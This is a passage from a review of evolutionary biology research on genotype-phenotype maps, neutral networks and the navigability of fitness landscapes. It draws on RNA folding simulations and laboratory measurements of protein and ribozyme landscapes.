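The pieces of a fragmented network can still be large. A shape of 100 bases with 30 pairs has about a billion combinations of orientations, but each combination has about 2.5 × 10³⁸ sequences compatible with the shape, and two of these can differ at every position. García-Martín and colleagues suggest that in long strands a shape has either few components or one that dominates. They infer this indirectly, from how well a formula for single components fits the sizes of whole phenotypes. But the pairing rule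 holds at any length, so one component could dominate only if some orientations produced the shape far more often than others, which was mostly not the case in 15-base RNA.

### Accessible paths to random targets

A population can leave its component by moving to a fitter shape, and it may then have no need to reach the old shape's other components. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert, in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, tested how often such moves lead to the fittest phenotype. They gave every phenotype a random fitness, chose a start and a target at random from the list of phenotypes, and gave the target the highest fitness. Genotypes with no proper phenotype, such as strands that don't fold, had a fitness of zero. They defined navigability as the probability that at least one accessible path leads from the start to the target.

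| Map | Phenotypes | Average genotypes per phenotype | Mean robustness | Navigability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, 12 bases | 58 | 40,000 | 0.47 | 97% |
| RNA, 15 bases | 431 | 800,000 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Polyominoes, 2 tiles | 14 | 600,000 | 0.49 | 91% |
| Polyominoes, 3 tiles | 147 | 100 million | 0.49 | 92% |
| HP protein filling a 5×5 square | 549 | 13,000 | 0.29 | 99.5% |
| HP protein filling a 3×3×3 cube | 49,807 | 160 | 0.12 | 67% |
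| HP protein free to take any form, 20 units | 5,311 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| HP protein free to take any form, 25 units | 107,337 | 8 | 0.10 | 1.3% |

Paths were common in six of the eight maps, even though fitness was assigned at random, so similar phenotypes did not tend to have similar fitness. The two exceptions were the maps for HP proteins that can fold into any shape on the grid. Nearly 98 per cent of their sequences have no single most stable fold, and the few that do are divided among thousands of phenotypes, so most networks are tiny and surrounded by lethal sequences.

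In four of the maps, Greenbury and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the phenotypes of randomly chosen genotypes. This breaks up the clusters of genotypes with the same phenotype but leaves each phenotype's share of genotypes unchanged. Without the clustering, navigability fell from 97 to 38 per cent for 12-base RNA, from 99.5 to 10 per cent for the 5×5 proteins, and from 67 per cent to zero for the 3×3×3 proteins. It rose slightly for the two-tile polyominoes, where every genotype has 56 neighbours and there are only 14 phenotypes, so random scattering puts most phenotypes within one mutation of any given genotype.

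The test is a limited guide to evolution because it counts a path however unlikely a population is to take it. Greenbury and colleagues simulated populations with a high mutation rate, using natural RNA shapes as starts and targets and giving the other shapes random fitness. The populations reached the target without losing fitness about 30 per cent of the time at 20 bases and almost never at 40. They did much better when a shape's fitness depended on its similarity to the target, and every run that finished within the computing limit succeeded. How much the landscape helps a population therefore depends heavily on how fitness relates to shape, which the maps do not specify. The maps also ignore that some molecules need particular bases in particular places, for example to bind a protein, which leaves fewer positions free to change.

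### Which components are peaks

Greenbury and colleagues attributed much of the navigability to robustness. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, trace it to evolvability instead. They treat each neutral component as a single point, since a population can move freely inside it. From this they derive that, when fitness is random, a component bordering ε phenotypes is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1). Summing these probabilities gives the expected number of peaks. Weighting each one by the component's share of all genotypes before summing gives the expected fraction of genotypes that lie on peaks. Both formulas matched simulations on nine maps.

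Robustness does not appear in either formula. It matters only because robust components tend to be large and to border many phenotypes. A pair of artificial maps separates the effect of size from the effect of bordering many phenotypes. In the first map, genotypes are strings written in a three-letter alphabet. One letter means "stop", and the phenotype is whatever comes before the first stop. Letters after it have no effect until a mutation removes the stop, and then they become part of a new phenotype. In the second map, the first stop cannot mutate. The components are the same size as in the first map, but they border fewer phenotypes, and the landscape has more peaks.

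Evolvability also affects how fit a population is when it gets stuck on a peak. If fitness is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a component that borders one other phenotype has a 1/2 chance of being a peak, and the average fitness of such peaks is 2/3. For a component that borders 99 phenotypes, the chance falls to 1/100 and the average rises to 0.99, because it must be fitter than all 99. Since large components usually border many phenotypes, large low peaks are rare. The HP proteins have many peaks, but most contain only a few genotypes.

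A map needs some minimum evolvability to be navigable at all. Suppose there are n phenotypes with one component each, and each component borders ε others at random. The average number of accessible paths from a random start to the top is then about

(1 + ε/n)ⁿ / n,

which is close to e^ε/n when n is large. If the average is below 0.1, at most one case in ten can have a path. With 10,000 phenotypes, ε has to be about 7 to reach this level, and with 100 million it has to be only about 16. An average above 0.1 guarantees nothing, because a few landscapes could have most of the paths. Real components are also more likely to border some phenotypes than others. Even so, the two maps that fell clearly below the threshold were indeed hard to navigate.

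### Ten pairing rules

There are ten distinct rules for which of four bases can pair with which. Natural RNA follows one, and some artificial bases follow others. Goldbach and colleagues built a map of 12-base sequences for each rule. Nobody has measured the folding energies for most of these rules, so the researchers ranked structures by how often each is the most stable in natural RNA and assumed that the ranking applies under the other rules. The method reproduced the main features of the natural map, but its accuracy for the other nine is unknown.

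They assigned random fitness values to each map 200 times and started 1,000 simulated populations on every resulting landscape. Each population had up to 1,000 mutations to reach the landscape's highest point. Navigability here means the fraction of populations that reached that point, which is a stricter test than whether a path exists. Average navigability exceeded 80 per cent under only three rules: the natural one, the same rule without G–U pairing, and one other. It exceeded 70 per cent under three more.

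Success varied with how much of the space local peaks occupied, not with how fragmented the map was. Across the ten rules, average success had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of genotypes on the highest peak as a fraction of those on all peaks. Under the two rules with the most space on local peaks, components bordered only 10 to 14 phenotypes on average, compared with more than 22 under most rules, as expected from the formula 1/(ε + 1). Fragmentation differed widely even among the successful rules. Without G–U, no single mutation can replace one pair with another, and the map breaks into more than 1,000 components, while the third successful rule gives only 37.

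Goldbach and colleagues also found that, under every rule, populations found the fittest phenotype more often when more genotypes produced it. But even when the fittest phenotype had the same share of genotypes, success rates differed widely between maps. When that share was about 1 per cent, roughly 60 per cent of populations found the fittest phenotype under the natural rule, compared with only about 10 per cent under one of the least successful rules.

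### Biomorphs

Biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate evolution, show the widest gap between whether an uphill path exists and how often populations reach the target. A short list of whole-number genes determines how each figure grows, and a mutation changes one gene by one unit. In the doctoral thesis *Adaptive landscapes across multiple scales*, Srivastava (2024) studied whether selection could turn simple figures into complex ones. Uphill paths existed, but populations rarely reached the complex targets.

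Of the simulated walks, 32 per cent got lost on large neutral plateaus. The rest stopped on local peaks, according to the later review by Srivastava and colleagues, who suggest two possible causes. Genes that change by only one unit at a time give each genotype few neighbours, and the map is strongly biased towards simple figures, so most mutations lead away from complex ones. Complex forms evolved more often in the thesis when the goal was loosened to accept figures that differed from the target in a few places.

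## Simulated populations and natural RNA

A population can fail to find a phenotype, even when a path to it is open, if the mutations that lead there seldom occur. This is the main challenge to the claim that neutral networks make rare phenotypes reachable. In simulations by Schaper and Louis (*The arrival of the frequent*, 2014), populations drifting on a neutral network found common phenotypes orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones. A common phenotype could also take over the population even when a fitter, rarer one was accessible.

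### How long a population waits

Take a population of N individuals, each with a genotype of L bases, and let each base mutate with probability μ when an individual reproduces. If few offspring carry more than one mutation, about NLμ mutants arise per generation. Let φ be the chance that a mutation produces the target, averaged over all genotypes on the neutral network. The expected number of target mutants per generation is then

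m = N × L × μ × φ.

The chance that a generation produces no target mutants is about e^(−m), and for T generations in a row it is e^(−mT). The average wait for the first target mutant is therefore 1/m generations, and half of all populations find the target within 0.69/m generations.

Suppose that a population produces one mutant per generation, and that each mutation has a 10⁻³ chance of producing one target and a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing another. The average waits are 1,000 and 1,000,000 generations. After 1,000 generations, 63 per cent of populations have produced the first target and 0.1 per cent have produced the second. A larger population or a higher mutation rate shortens both waits, but the second remains 1,000 times longer than the first.

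This derivation assumes that the population is spread widely enough for its mutants to be typical of the whole network. If NLμ is well below 1, nearly everyone shares one genotype. Neutral mutants then arise at a rate of NLμρ per generation, where ρ is the robustness, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing the rest. The population therefore moves to a new genotype about once every 1/(Lμρ) generations. An RNA genotype has 3L neighbours, so the chance that it borders a rare target is about 3Lφ. A population much larger than L usually tries all the neighbours of its genotype before it moves on. It has to visit 1/(3Lφ) genotypes on average, so the average wait is

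1/(3Lφ) × 1/(Lμρ) = 1/(3L²μρφ).

The wait no longer depends on N, because extra copies of the same genotype add nothing new to the search, but it is still inversely proportional to φ. Between the two extremes, the wait is longer than the first formula predicts. In one simulation with 1.2 mutants per generation and randomly scattered phenotypes, it was about ten times longer for all but the most common targets.

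If the neighbours of a network were a random sample of all genotypes, φ would equal the target's share of all genotypes. In RNA the two are roughly proportional, with a lot of scatter. Schaper and Louis folded all 10¹² sequences of 20 bases, which form 11,219 shapes, and let populations of 100 drift on the largest component of the third most common shape. This component borders 8,639 other shapes. The most common of these appeared within about 1,000 generations, but 43 per cent had not appeared after two billion. They estimate that finding them all would take more than 10¹³ generations.

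Neighbouring RNA sequences tend to be one mutation away from the same shapes, so a population has to drift further to find new ones. The population of 100 explored only about as fast as the first formula predicts for seven individuals. But this slowed the search for common and rare shapes by about the same factor, so shapes were still found in much the same order. Shapes with nearly equal φ still differed about tenfold in waiting time, which is small compared with the total range of ten orders of magnitude.

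### The arrival of the frequent

Selection cannot favour a phenotype before some individual has it. Schaper and Louis used 12-base RNA to test how this affects adaptation. They started a population of 1,000 on a component of 1,932 sequences that borders two fitter shapes. A mutation produced the first shape with probability 0.067 and the second with probability 0.0015, and no single mutation led from one shape to the other. The first was much more likely to take over, even when the second was much fitter. They call this "the arrival of the frequent".

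A rare shape can offset such a bias if its fitness advantage is large enough. A single mutant with a small advantage s spreads through a large population with a probability of about 2s, and otherwise its descendants die out by chance. The common shape arises about 45 times as often, so the rare one needs roughly 45 times the common shape's advantage to take over equally often. In the simulation the common shape had an advantage of 0.2 per cent, so the rare one would need about 9 per cent. It can need even more, because a population that stays at one genotype for a long time produces the same mutants repeatedly. If a single mutation of that genotype produces the common shape, that shape gets many chances to spread.

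With unlimited time, a population might still find the rare phenotype later, unless no accessible path remains once the common phenotype has taken over, as in this test. The environment may also change again before the population finds it. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports that the effect also occurs in biomorphs.

### Easy to enter, hard to leave

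Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008), in *The Ascent of the Abundant*, let populations evolve towards a target shape under selection instead of drifting. They used 12-base RNA, made fitness rise with similarity to the target, and ran 2,400 populations of 1,000 individuals for a million generations each. Of the twelve target shapes, the most common had 218,576 sequences that fold into it and the rarest had 109. An accessible path to the target always existed, but populations reached common targets much more often than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.76 between abundance and success. The abundance of the starting shape made no difference. In the failed runs, the target shape never appeared.

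Among successful runs, the time taken to find the target did not depend on how common it was, which seems to conflict with the waiting-time formula. One likely reason is that a run counted as successful only if it found the target within a million generations, so the comparison leaves out the longest waits.

Cowperthwaite and colleagues concluded that large neutral networks are more likely to impede evolution than to help it. This is compatible with Wagner's finding that populations with a common shape encounter more new shapes, because the two studies measured different things. Common shapes border more shapes than rare ones do, but Cowperthwaite and colleagues found that most mutations that change a common shape produce another common shape. A population on a large network therefore has many rare shapes within one mutation but seldom produces any particular one.

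Large networks are also easier to enter than to leave. Any mutation can be reversed, so every link between two networks runs both ways. Suppose 1,000 single-mutation links join a network of a million sequences to a network of 1,000. Sequences on the small network then have an average of one link each to the large network, while those on the large network have an average of a thousandth of a link back. A random mutation is therefore 1,000 times more likely to lead from the small network to the large one than the other way. Aguirre and colleagues list this asymmetry as one cause of "entropic" trapping, in which a population stays on a large network because exits are scarce, even if fitter phenotypes lie next to it.

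Multiple mutations weaken the constraint. In the 12-base map, on average about 43 of the 58 other shapes are within one mutation of a given shape, 54 are within two and 57 are within three. At high mutation rates, rare shapes may therefore be easier to reach than we would expect from single mutations alone.

### Survival of the flattest

Common phenotypes also have an advantage after they arise, because they tend to be more robust. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, illustrate this with two strains. In strain A one mutation in ten is neutral, in strain B one in five, and all other mutations are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 per cent of A's offspring survive, compared with 60 per cent of B's. If every offspring carries one, the figures are 10 and 20 per cent. If A reproduces 1.5 times as fast as B, it outcompetes B at low mutation rates,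 but B outcompetes A once more than about 91 per cent of offspring carry a mutation.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) found this effect in computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program always won at low rates and the slower one at high rates, even in two pairs where the speeds differed more than tenfold. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter fitness peaks, where mutations did less damage, so biologists call the effect "survival of the flattest".

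The flatter phenotype wins because it outgrows a competitor that is already present. In the arrival of the frequent, the fitter phenotype often loses because it appears too late or not at all. This can happen even when mutations are rare.

Catalán, García-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness*, worked out how much a phenotype's size, meaning its number of genotypes, adds to its fitness in the long run. Let r be the number of copies that an individual makes per generation and u the probability that a copy carries a mutation. D is again the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. A fraction D/3L of RNA mutants keep the phenotype, so its effective fitness is

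r × (1 − u + u × D/3L).

Robustness grows with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of neutral neighbours. In 16-base RNA it adds about four, out of 48 neighbours. If one shape has 1,000 times as many sequences as another, the fraction of its mutants that keep the shape is therefore about 24 percentage points higher. The rarer shape can make up for this by replicating about 2.5 per cent faster when one copy in ten carries a mutation, or about 0.02 per cent faster when one copy in a thousand does. But the same difference in size can make the rarer shape take 1,000 times as long to appear. At most mutation rates, size therefore affects which phenotype appears first far more than which one takes over once both are present.

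The exception is when two shapes replicate at nearly the same rate. In 14-base RNA, when two shapes replicated equally fast, a tenfold difference in neutral network size was enough to leave the smaller network almost empty in the long run.

### Shapes in nature

If evolution mostly uses the shapes that mutation often produces, natural RNA should resemble random RNA. In 2015 Dingle and colleagues tested this with fRNAdb, a database of functional non-coding RNA, which does its job without encoding a protein. The sequences they used ranged from 20 bases long (7,327 fruit-fly sequences) to 126 bases long (291 sequences). For each sequence they predicted the shape and estimated how many sequences fold into it. They compared the results with the shapes that random sequences fold into and with shapes drawn with equal probability from all possible shapes.

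Natural RNA closely matched the random sequences and was far from the evenly drawn shapes. At 126 bases, a random sequence typically folds into a shape shared by about 10⁵¹·⁵ sequences, nearly ten trillion times as many as the roughly 10³⁸·⁶ that share a typical shape from the full list. Robustness and the number of stems, which are unbroken runs of paired bases, followed the same pattern. Random sequences of 55 bases usually form three or four stems, and the hammerhead ribozyme, a natural RNA that cuts itself, has three, while evenly drawn shapes have about ten.

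This match could have been an artifact of the folding program, whose errors might make natural structures look like those of random sequences. Dingle and colleagues therefore also checked 214 structures that other researchers had determined by experiment. In most of them, the number of stems was within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences of the same length.

A follow-up by Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, compared how often each shape occurs in nature and among random sequences. It used a larger database, RNAcentral, at six lengths from 40 to 126 bases, and grouped together shapes that differ only in detail. One to five million random sequences per length produced 224 of the 225 groups found in nature. At 126 bases, natural RNA fell into only 68 of an estimated 10¹² possible groups.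 The groups most common among random sequences were also the most common in nature, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. Coarser groups take fewer random sequences to find. At 55 bases, producing all the natural shapes took about 10,000 random sequences with the coarsest grouping and about ten million with the finest.

### Could selection explain the match?

Selection would produce a similar pattern if the shapes that are common among random sequences were also the most useful, for example because they were more stable. Cowperthwaite and colleagues tested this in 239 families of functional RNA from another database, Rfam. They shuffled the bases of each sequence 500 times to compare natural sequences with shuffled ones. The shapes were too long for them to count the sequences that fold into each one, so they used the presence of long, unbroken stems as a proxy for how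 common a shape is. This proxy distinguished natural from shuffled sequences with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stability scored only 0.62, so the researchers argued that selection for stability could not be the whole explanation.

Shuffled sequences already fold mostly into common shapes. If natural shapes are even more common, something else must explain the difference, such as selection for long stems or the drift of large populations towards robust genotypes. Dingle and colleagues also found a slight sign of selection in their 2015 data, where natural RNA had slightly more paired bases than random RNA. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* (2023) also reports differences between the two in the numbers of bulges and loops.

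The match in frequencies is harder to attribute to selection alone, because selection would have to favour shapes in roughly the proportions in which random sequences produce them, across many functions and several lengths. However, the frequencies are imperfect evidence. Many database sequences descend from common ancestors, so a shape may be frequent because one successful molecule spread to many species, not because evolution found it many times. Researchers' interests also affect what enters a database, and Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues use this to explain why the shape of transfer RNA is more frequent than they predicted.

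Catalán and colleagues also raise the possibility that hardly any rare phenotypes are much fitter than the common ones. Evolution would then use common shapes because rare ones offer little advantage, not because it fails to find them. The databases cannot settle this, since they contain only shapes that evolution did find.

### How connection and share fit together

The waiting-time formula appears to undermine most of Wagner's case. If φ equals a target's share, a drifting population needs about as many mutants to find the target as a random search needs draws, so the network provides no shortcut.

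But evolution reaches new sequences by mutating existing ones, not by drawing them at random, and a 20-base sequence has only 60 single mutants. In Schaper and Louis's simulation, drift along a single component of a neutral network brought 8,639 shapes within one mutation, and the population found 4,933 of them without losing fitness. A neutral network thus lets a population sample much of the space through single mutations. With enough mutants, such a search can find phenotypes that are extremely rare in absolute terms. A microbial population that produces a billion diverse mutants per generation would find a target with a φ of 10⁻¹² in about 1,000 generations.

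Selection can do better than random sampling by dividing a long wait into shorter ones. Suppose a target has a φ of 10⁻⁶ from the starting network, but a fitter intermediate has a φ of 10⁻³, and the target has a φ of 10⁻³ from that intermediate. At one mutant per generation, the wait falls from a million generations to about 2,000, plus the time the intermediate needs to take over. This may be why the simulated populations of Greenbury and colleagues reached natural RNA shapes far more often when fitness rose with similarity to the target.

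Evolution also doesn't have to find the best phenotype. Suppose that replication speed follows a bell curve and is unrelated to how common a shape is. By the formulas of Catalán and colleagues, the fastest of all 100-base RNA shapes is then about 10.5 standard deviations above the average, and the fastest of the common ones is about 9.3 above it. The difference is small because extreme values are rare on a bell curve. It would be much larger if a few rare shapes were far better than everything else, or if only one particular rare shape worked.

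In the 20-base simulation, the 2,580 shapes that the component did not border never appeared, although some of them were common in the space as a whole. Among the shapes it did border, φ predicted the order of discovery and was roughly proportional to share. Connection lets a population find phenotypes that are rare in absolute terms, but relative share still largely determines which ones it finds first. Fitter intermediates can change that order, but they don't remove the bias towards common phenotypes. In simulations by Cowperthwaite and colleagues, populations still missed the rare targets most often, even though selection favoured every step towards the target.

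## Laboratory evolution and measured landscapes

A folding program can predict which bases in an RNA strand will pair with each other, but not whether the strand does anything useful. Experiments can measure function directly. They can also measure what share of random proteins do a particular job, which Salisbury and Maynard Smith could only guess at.

### The share of random proteins that bind ATP

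In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) looked for proteins that bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They made 6 × 10¹² proteins of 80 random amino acids and attached each to the RNA that encodes it. They kept the proteins that bound ATP, copied the attached RNA, made new proteins from the copies and repeated the cycle. Four proteins remained, unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein. Allowing for working proteins lost in the procedure, they estimated that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins binds ATP, and they noted that random RNA yields working molecules at a similar rate.

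There are about 10¹⁰⁴ sequences of 80 amino acids, so even the largest libraries of this kind, with about 10¹³ proteins, are an extremely sparse sample, as *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* points out. This does not undermine the estimated share of proteins that bind ATP, because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of hits. With only four hits, chance alone leaves the share uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. If the share is similar at other lengths, the 10⁵⁰ proteins that evolution may have tried would include about 10³⁹ that bind ATP, even if evolution had drawn them at random.

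But binding is one of the simplest things a protein can do. Enzymes also have to hold several chemical groups in precise positions, so the share of random proteins that work as enzymes is presumably much smaller. Proteins from the first eight rounds of selection also seem to have needed the attached RNA to bind ATP, so fewer than one in 10¹¹ may work without it. We also can't tell from the share which working proteins are neighbours.

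### Where two networks meet

In 2000 Erik Schultes and David Bartel built an RNA sequence that can fold into either of two ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. One ribozyme comes from the hepatitis delta virus (HDV) and cuts itself, and the other is a laboratory-made ligase that joins itself to another piece of RNA. The two folds have no base pairs in common. A few mutations turned the shared sequence into a highly active version of either ribozyme, and from there Schultes and Bartel reached each original ribozyme in small steps that preserved its activity. The two originals differ at 67 positions, so sequences with two unrelated functions can spread far enough through the space of possible sequences to meet.

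Schultes and Bartel tested selected sequences along a route. Bendixsen, Collet and colleagues (2019), in *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation*, tested a complete set of sequences around the meeting point. They chose active versions of the two ribozymes that were 14 mutations apart, made all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of those mutations, and tested each one for both reactions.

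The distance between the two networks depends on how active a sequence must be to count as working. If it must be at least as active as the reference ribozyme, the networks are about seven mutations apart on average. If a tenth of that activity is enough, most sequences are one or two mutations from the other network. With no minimum, 9,032 of the 16,384 sequences perform both reactions, though most do so very weakly and none exceeds the reference level in both. In this block, a population usually has to pass through less active sequences to move from one function to the other. It could do so without harm if it had a spare copy of the gene.

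Bendixsen and colleagues simulated that case, in which one copy keeps the old function and selection acts on the other for the new one. Populations that started with a good HDV sequence often evolved into good ligases. Populations evolving from ligase to HDV stayed at very low activity for all 1,000 generations. The HDV landscape has 982 peaks, compared with 68 for the ligase, so a population that has some of the new function may still be unable to improve it.

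The researchers had designed the block around a sequence already known to perform both functions, so these results do not show how often two networks meet elsewhere. Other experiments have directly demonstrated extended networks for a single function. Rotrattanadumrong and Yokobayashi (2022), in *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network*, measured all 65,536 combinations of the 16 mutations that separate two active ligase ribozymes, and found many neutral paths between them. They note that other recent experiments had found little evidence of large neutral networks, although theory predicts them. Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, worked with circuits of three genes that repress one another. They built three connected networks of these circuits in the bacterium *E. coli*, each network with its own phenotype.

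### Robustness and hidden variation

Most proteins are only just stable enough to hold their shape, so many mutations ruin them by making them unfold. A protein with extra stability can tolerate more of these mutations. In 2006 Jesse Bloom and colleagues tested whether extra stability also helps a protein gain new functions. They mutated two versions of the enzyme cytochrome P450 BM3, one barely stable and one that withstands higher temperatures. Mutants of the stable version were more likely to have new or improved functions. Some new activities, such as modifying the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen, required mutations so destabilising that only the stable version could tolerate them.

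In Wagner's RNA data, by contrast, more robust sequences had fewer new shapes one mutation away. The phenotype there was the shape, whereas a mutation can change what a protein does without changing its fold. A robust fold can therefore make new functions easier to reach in a single mutation, without drift.

Other experiments tested whether drift can speed up adaptation, as the model of Draghi and colleagues predicts. In 2011 Eric Hayden, Evandro Ferrada and Andreas Wagner let populations of a ribozyme accumulate mutations while selecting only for its existing activity. This produced hidden variation, meaning genetic differences with little effect on the current function. When given a new target molecule, these populations adapted faster than a control population without the hidden variation. Some variants already worked better on the new target before selection for it began.

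Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Wagner ran a similar test in 2019 with a fluorescent protein. They first let populations accumulate variation while keeping the protein yellow, then selected for green. These populations ended up fitter and more diverse than the controls, which converged on similar genotypes. Some of the accumulated mutations were slightly harmful, but they helped because they relaxed constraints on the order in which the beneficial mutations had to occur. So the populations benefited from crossing shallow dips in fitness as well as from moving along a neutral network.

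In simulations by Bendixsen and colleagues, populations that started at the best ligase sequence and were immediately selected for HDV activity never reached the highest HDV peak. After 400 or more generations of neutral drift, some populations reached it, but others ended on lower peaks than populations that had not drifted. The measured speed-up counts only the time after selection for the new function begins, so it leaves out the generations spent drifting.

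### Direct paths and detours

In Maynard Smith's word game, every intermediate word must mean something. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues tested a similar constraint in β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics. Five mutations together make the enzyme much more effective. They can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and the researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations to find which orders were possible under selection. Resistance rises at every step in only 18 of the 120, according to the review by Srivastava and colleagues.

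The other 102 orders are closed because a mutation that helps in one genetic background can be harmful in another, which geneticists call sign epistasis. In the most severe form, each of two mutations is harmful alone but the pair is beneficial. Maynard Smith worried about this case. A landscape with no neutral mutations can have more than one peak only if it contains at least one such pair.

Selection removes harmful mutants, so a population blocked on one path stays as it is until a different mutation arises. Closed paths reduce the chance of reaching the best enzyme only if the open ones also lead to dead ends. The share of paths that are open, 18 out of 120 or 15 per cent, is therefore not the probability that evolution reaches that enzyme.

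The 120 paths also include only direct ones, which use no mutations except those five. In 2016 Nicholas Wu and colleagues tested about 149,000 of the 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids at four positions in GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. Harmful intermediates blocked many direct paths, but a population could often get around them by gaining an extra mutation and losing it later. For example, suppose AB must become ab, and aB and Ab are both harmful. With only two letters at each position, the population is stuck. If a third letter, c, also works at the first position, the population may be able to go from AB to cB, then cb, then ab.

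Extra letters help because they give every genotype more neighbours. If fitness were random, a genotype with four variable positions and two possible letters at each would have four neighbours and a 1/5 chance of being a peak. With all 20 amino acids possible at each position, it would have 76 neighbours and a 1/77 chance. Real proteins benefit less because, under the genetic code, a single nucleotide mutation cannot make many of these amino acid changes, so an analysis that ignores the code overstates the number of open paths.

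### Many peaks, with high ones in reach

Larger experiments let researchers study whole landscapes. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) studied dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an essential enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited the gene in *E. coli* to produce nearly all of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible combinations of nine DNA bases that encode three amino acids in the enzyme's working pocket. They then grew the bacteria together in the drug and sequenced the gene before and after to see which variants had multiplied.

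About 7 per cent of the variants worked, far more than the one in 10¹¹ for ATP binding, even though catalysing a reaction is harder. The share was higher because the rest of the enzyme was already in place. Sequences close to a working protein work far more often than random ones, as Maynard Smith supposed in 1970.

Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 variants, comprising the working ones and their non-working neighbours. It has 514 peaks, of which 74 are high and give at least 100 times the resistance of the natural enzyme. The researchers simulated a million walks from random variants, taking only uphill steps, and 76.5 per cent ended on a high peak. Drawing variants at random would take about 1,800 tries on average to find a high peak. The successful walks took 5.6 steps on average, with at most 27 mutants to try at each step. In more realistic simulations of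 whole populations, 73 per cent reached a high peak, most of them within 10,000 generations.

Much of this is due to a single position. All 74 high peaks have one of two similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, in the middle of the three positions, and 78 per cent of the walks that reached these peaks began by acquiring one of the two. From there, almost every uphill path leads to a high peak. Across the landscape, a variant has on average about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and two to low ones. The shortest uphill path to a high peak is on average less than one mutation longer than the most direct route.

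Chance largely determines which high peak a population reaches. When Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from the same variant, they ended on about 30 different high peaks on average. The enzyme's resistance is therefore much easier to predict than its sequence.

High peaks were harder to reach in a landscape from the same laboratory. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, studied TetR, a protein that switches genes off by binding to a short stretch of DNA. They varied eight bases of this stretch and measured how strongly TetR repressed a fluorescent protein. The landscape has 2,092 peaks, but only 58 of them give stronger repression than the natural sequence. About 20 per cent of simulated walks reached one of these 58, which make up about 3 per cent of the peaks. Detours did matter here, because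 the shortest uphill path to a high peak was on average two mutations longer than the direct route.

The number of TetR peaks is probably inflated. The researchers had enough data for only 27 per cent of the 65,536 sequences, so an average sequence had about eight measured neighbours out of 24. If repression were random, a sequence with eight measured neighbours would look like a peak one time in nine, compared with one in 25 if all its neighbours had been measured. Westmann and colleagues argue that the gaps introduce little bias, because strong and weak sequences had about equally many measured neighbours. That makes the gaps less likely to favour high or low peaks, but it does not correct the total. False peaks also stop simulated walks early, so the true success rate may be higher than 20 per cent. However, the walks assume that stronger repression always makes bacteria fitter, which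 is false when tetracycline, the antibiotic TetR responds to, is constantly present.

### The dispute over basin size

Papkou and colleagues explained their result by the size of each peak's basin, the set of genotypes from which at least one uphill path leads to the peak. In the DHFR landscape, the median basin covers 69 per cent of the landscape for high peaks but only 28 variants for low peaks. High peaks also have larger basins in the TetR landscape and in the landscapes of three other *E. coli* regulators described in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*. This suggested that evolution might generally find high peaks easily, even on rugged landscapes.

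Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested this on six measured landscapes, including DHFR and GB1. In all six, peak height and basin size were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.97. But the proportion of walks that reached a high peak ranged from 32 to 97 per cent, counting the highest 14 per cent of peaks as high, as Papkou and colleagues had. The landscape of a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone had the strongest correlation but the lowest success rate.

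One reason is that a correlation measures how consistently basins grow with height, not by how much. If the lowest peak's basin has 1,000 genotypes and each higher peak's has one more than the one below, the correlation is almost perfect, but walks are hardly more likely to reach the higher peaks. Another reason is that basins overlap. Suppose a genotype has ten uphill neighbours, of which nine lead only to a low peak and one leads only to a high peak. The genotype belongs to both basins, but a walk of random uphill steps from it reaches the high peak only one time in ten. On the DHFR landscape, nearly half of all variants belong to the basins of all 74 high peaks.

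Peaks can have large basins even when the landscape has no pattern. The review by Srivastava and colleagues cites a 2026 calculation by Daniel Oros and Joachim Krug for landscapes in which every genotype has a random fitness. For long sequences with four letters, the average peak's basin contains about 53 per cent of all genotypes. But when Li and Zhang simulated random landscapes with five to ten positions, only about 25 per cent of walks reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks. Similarly, in a model of antibiotic resistance in *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, every peak is accessible from the natural genotype at intermediate drug doses, but populations that start there do not always reach the fittest peak.

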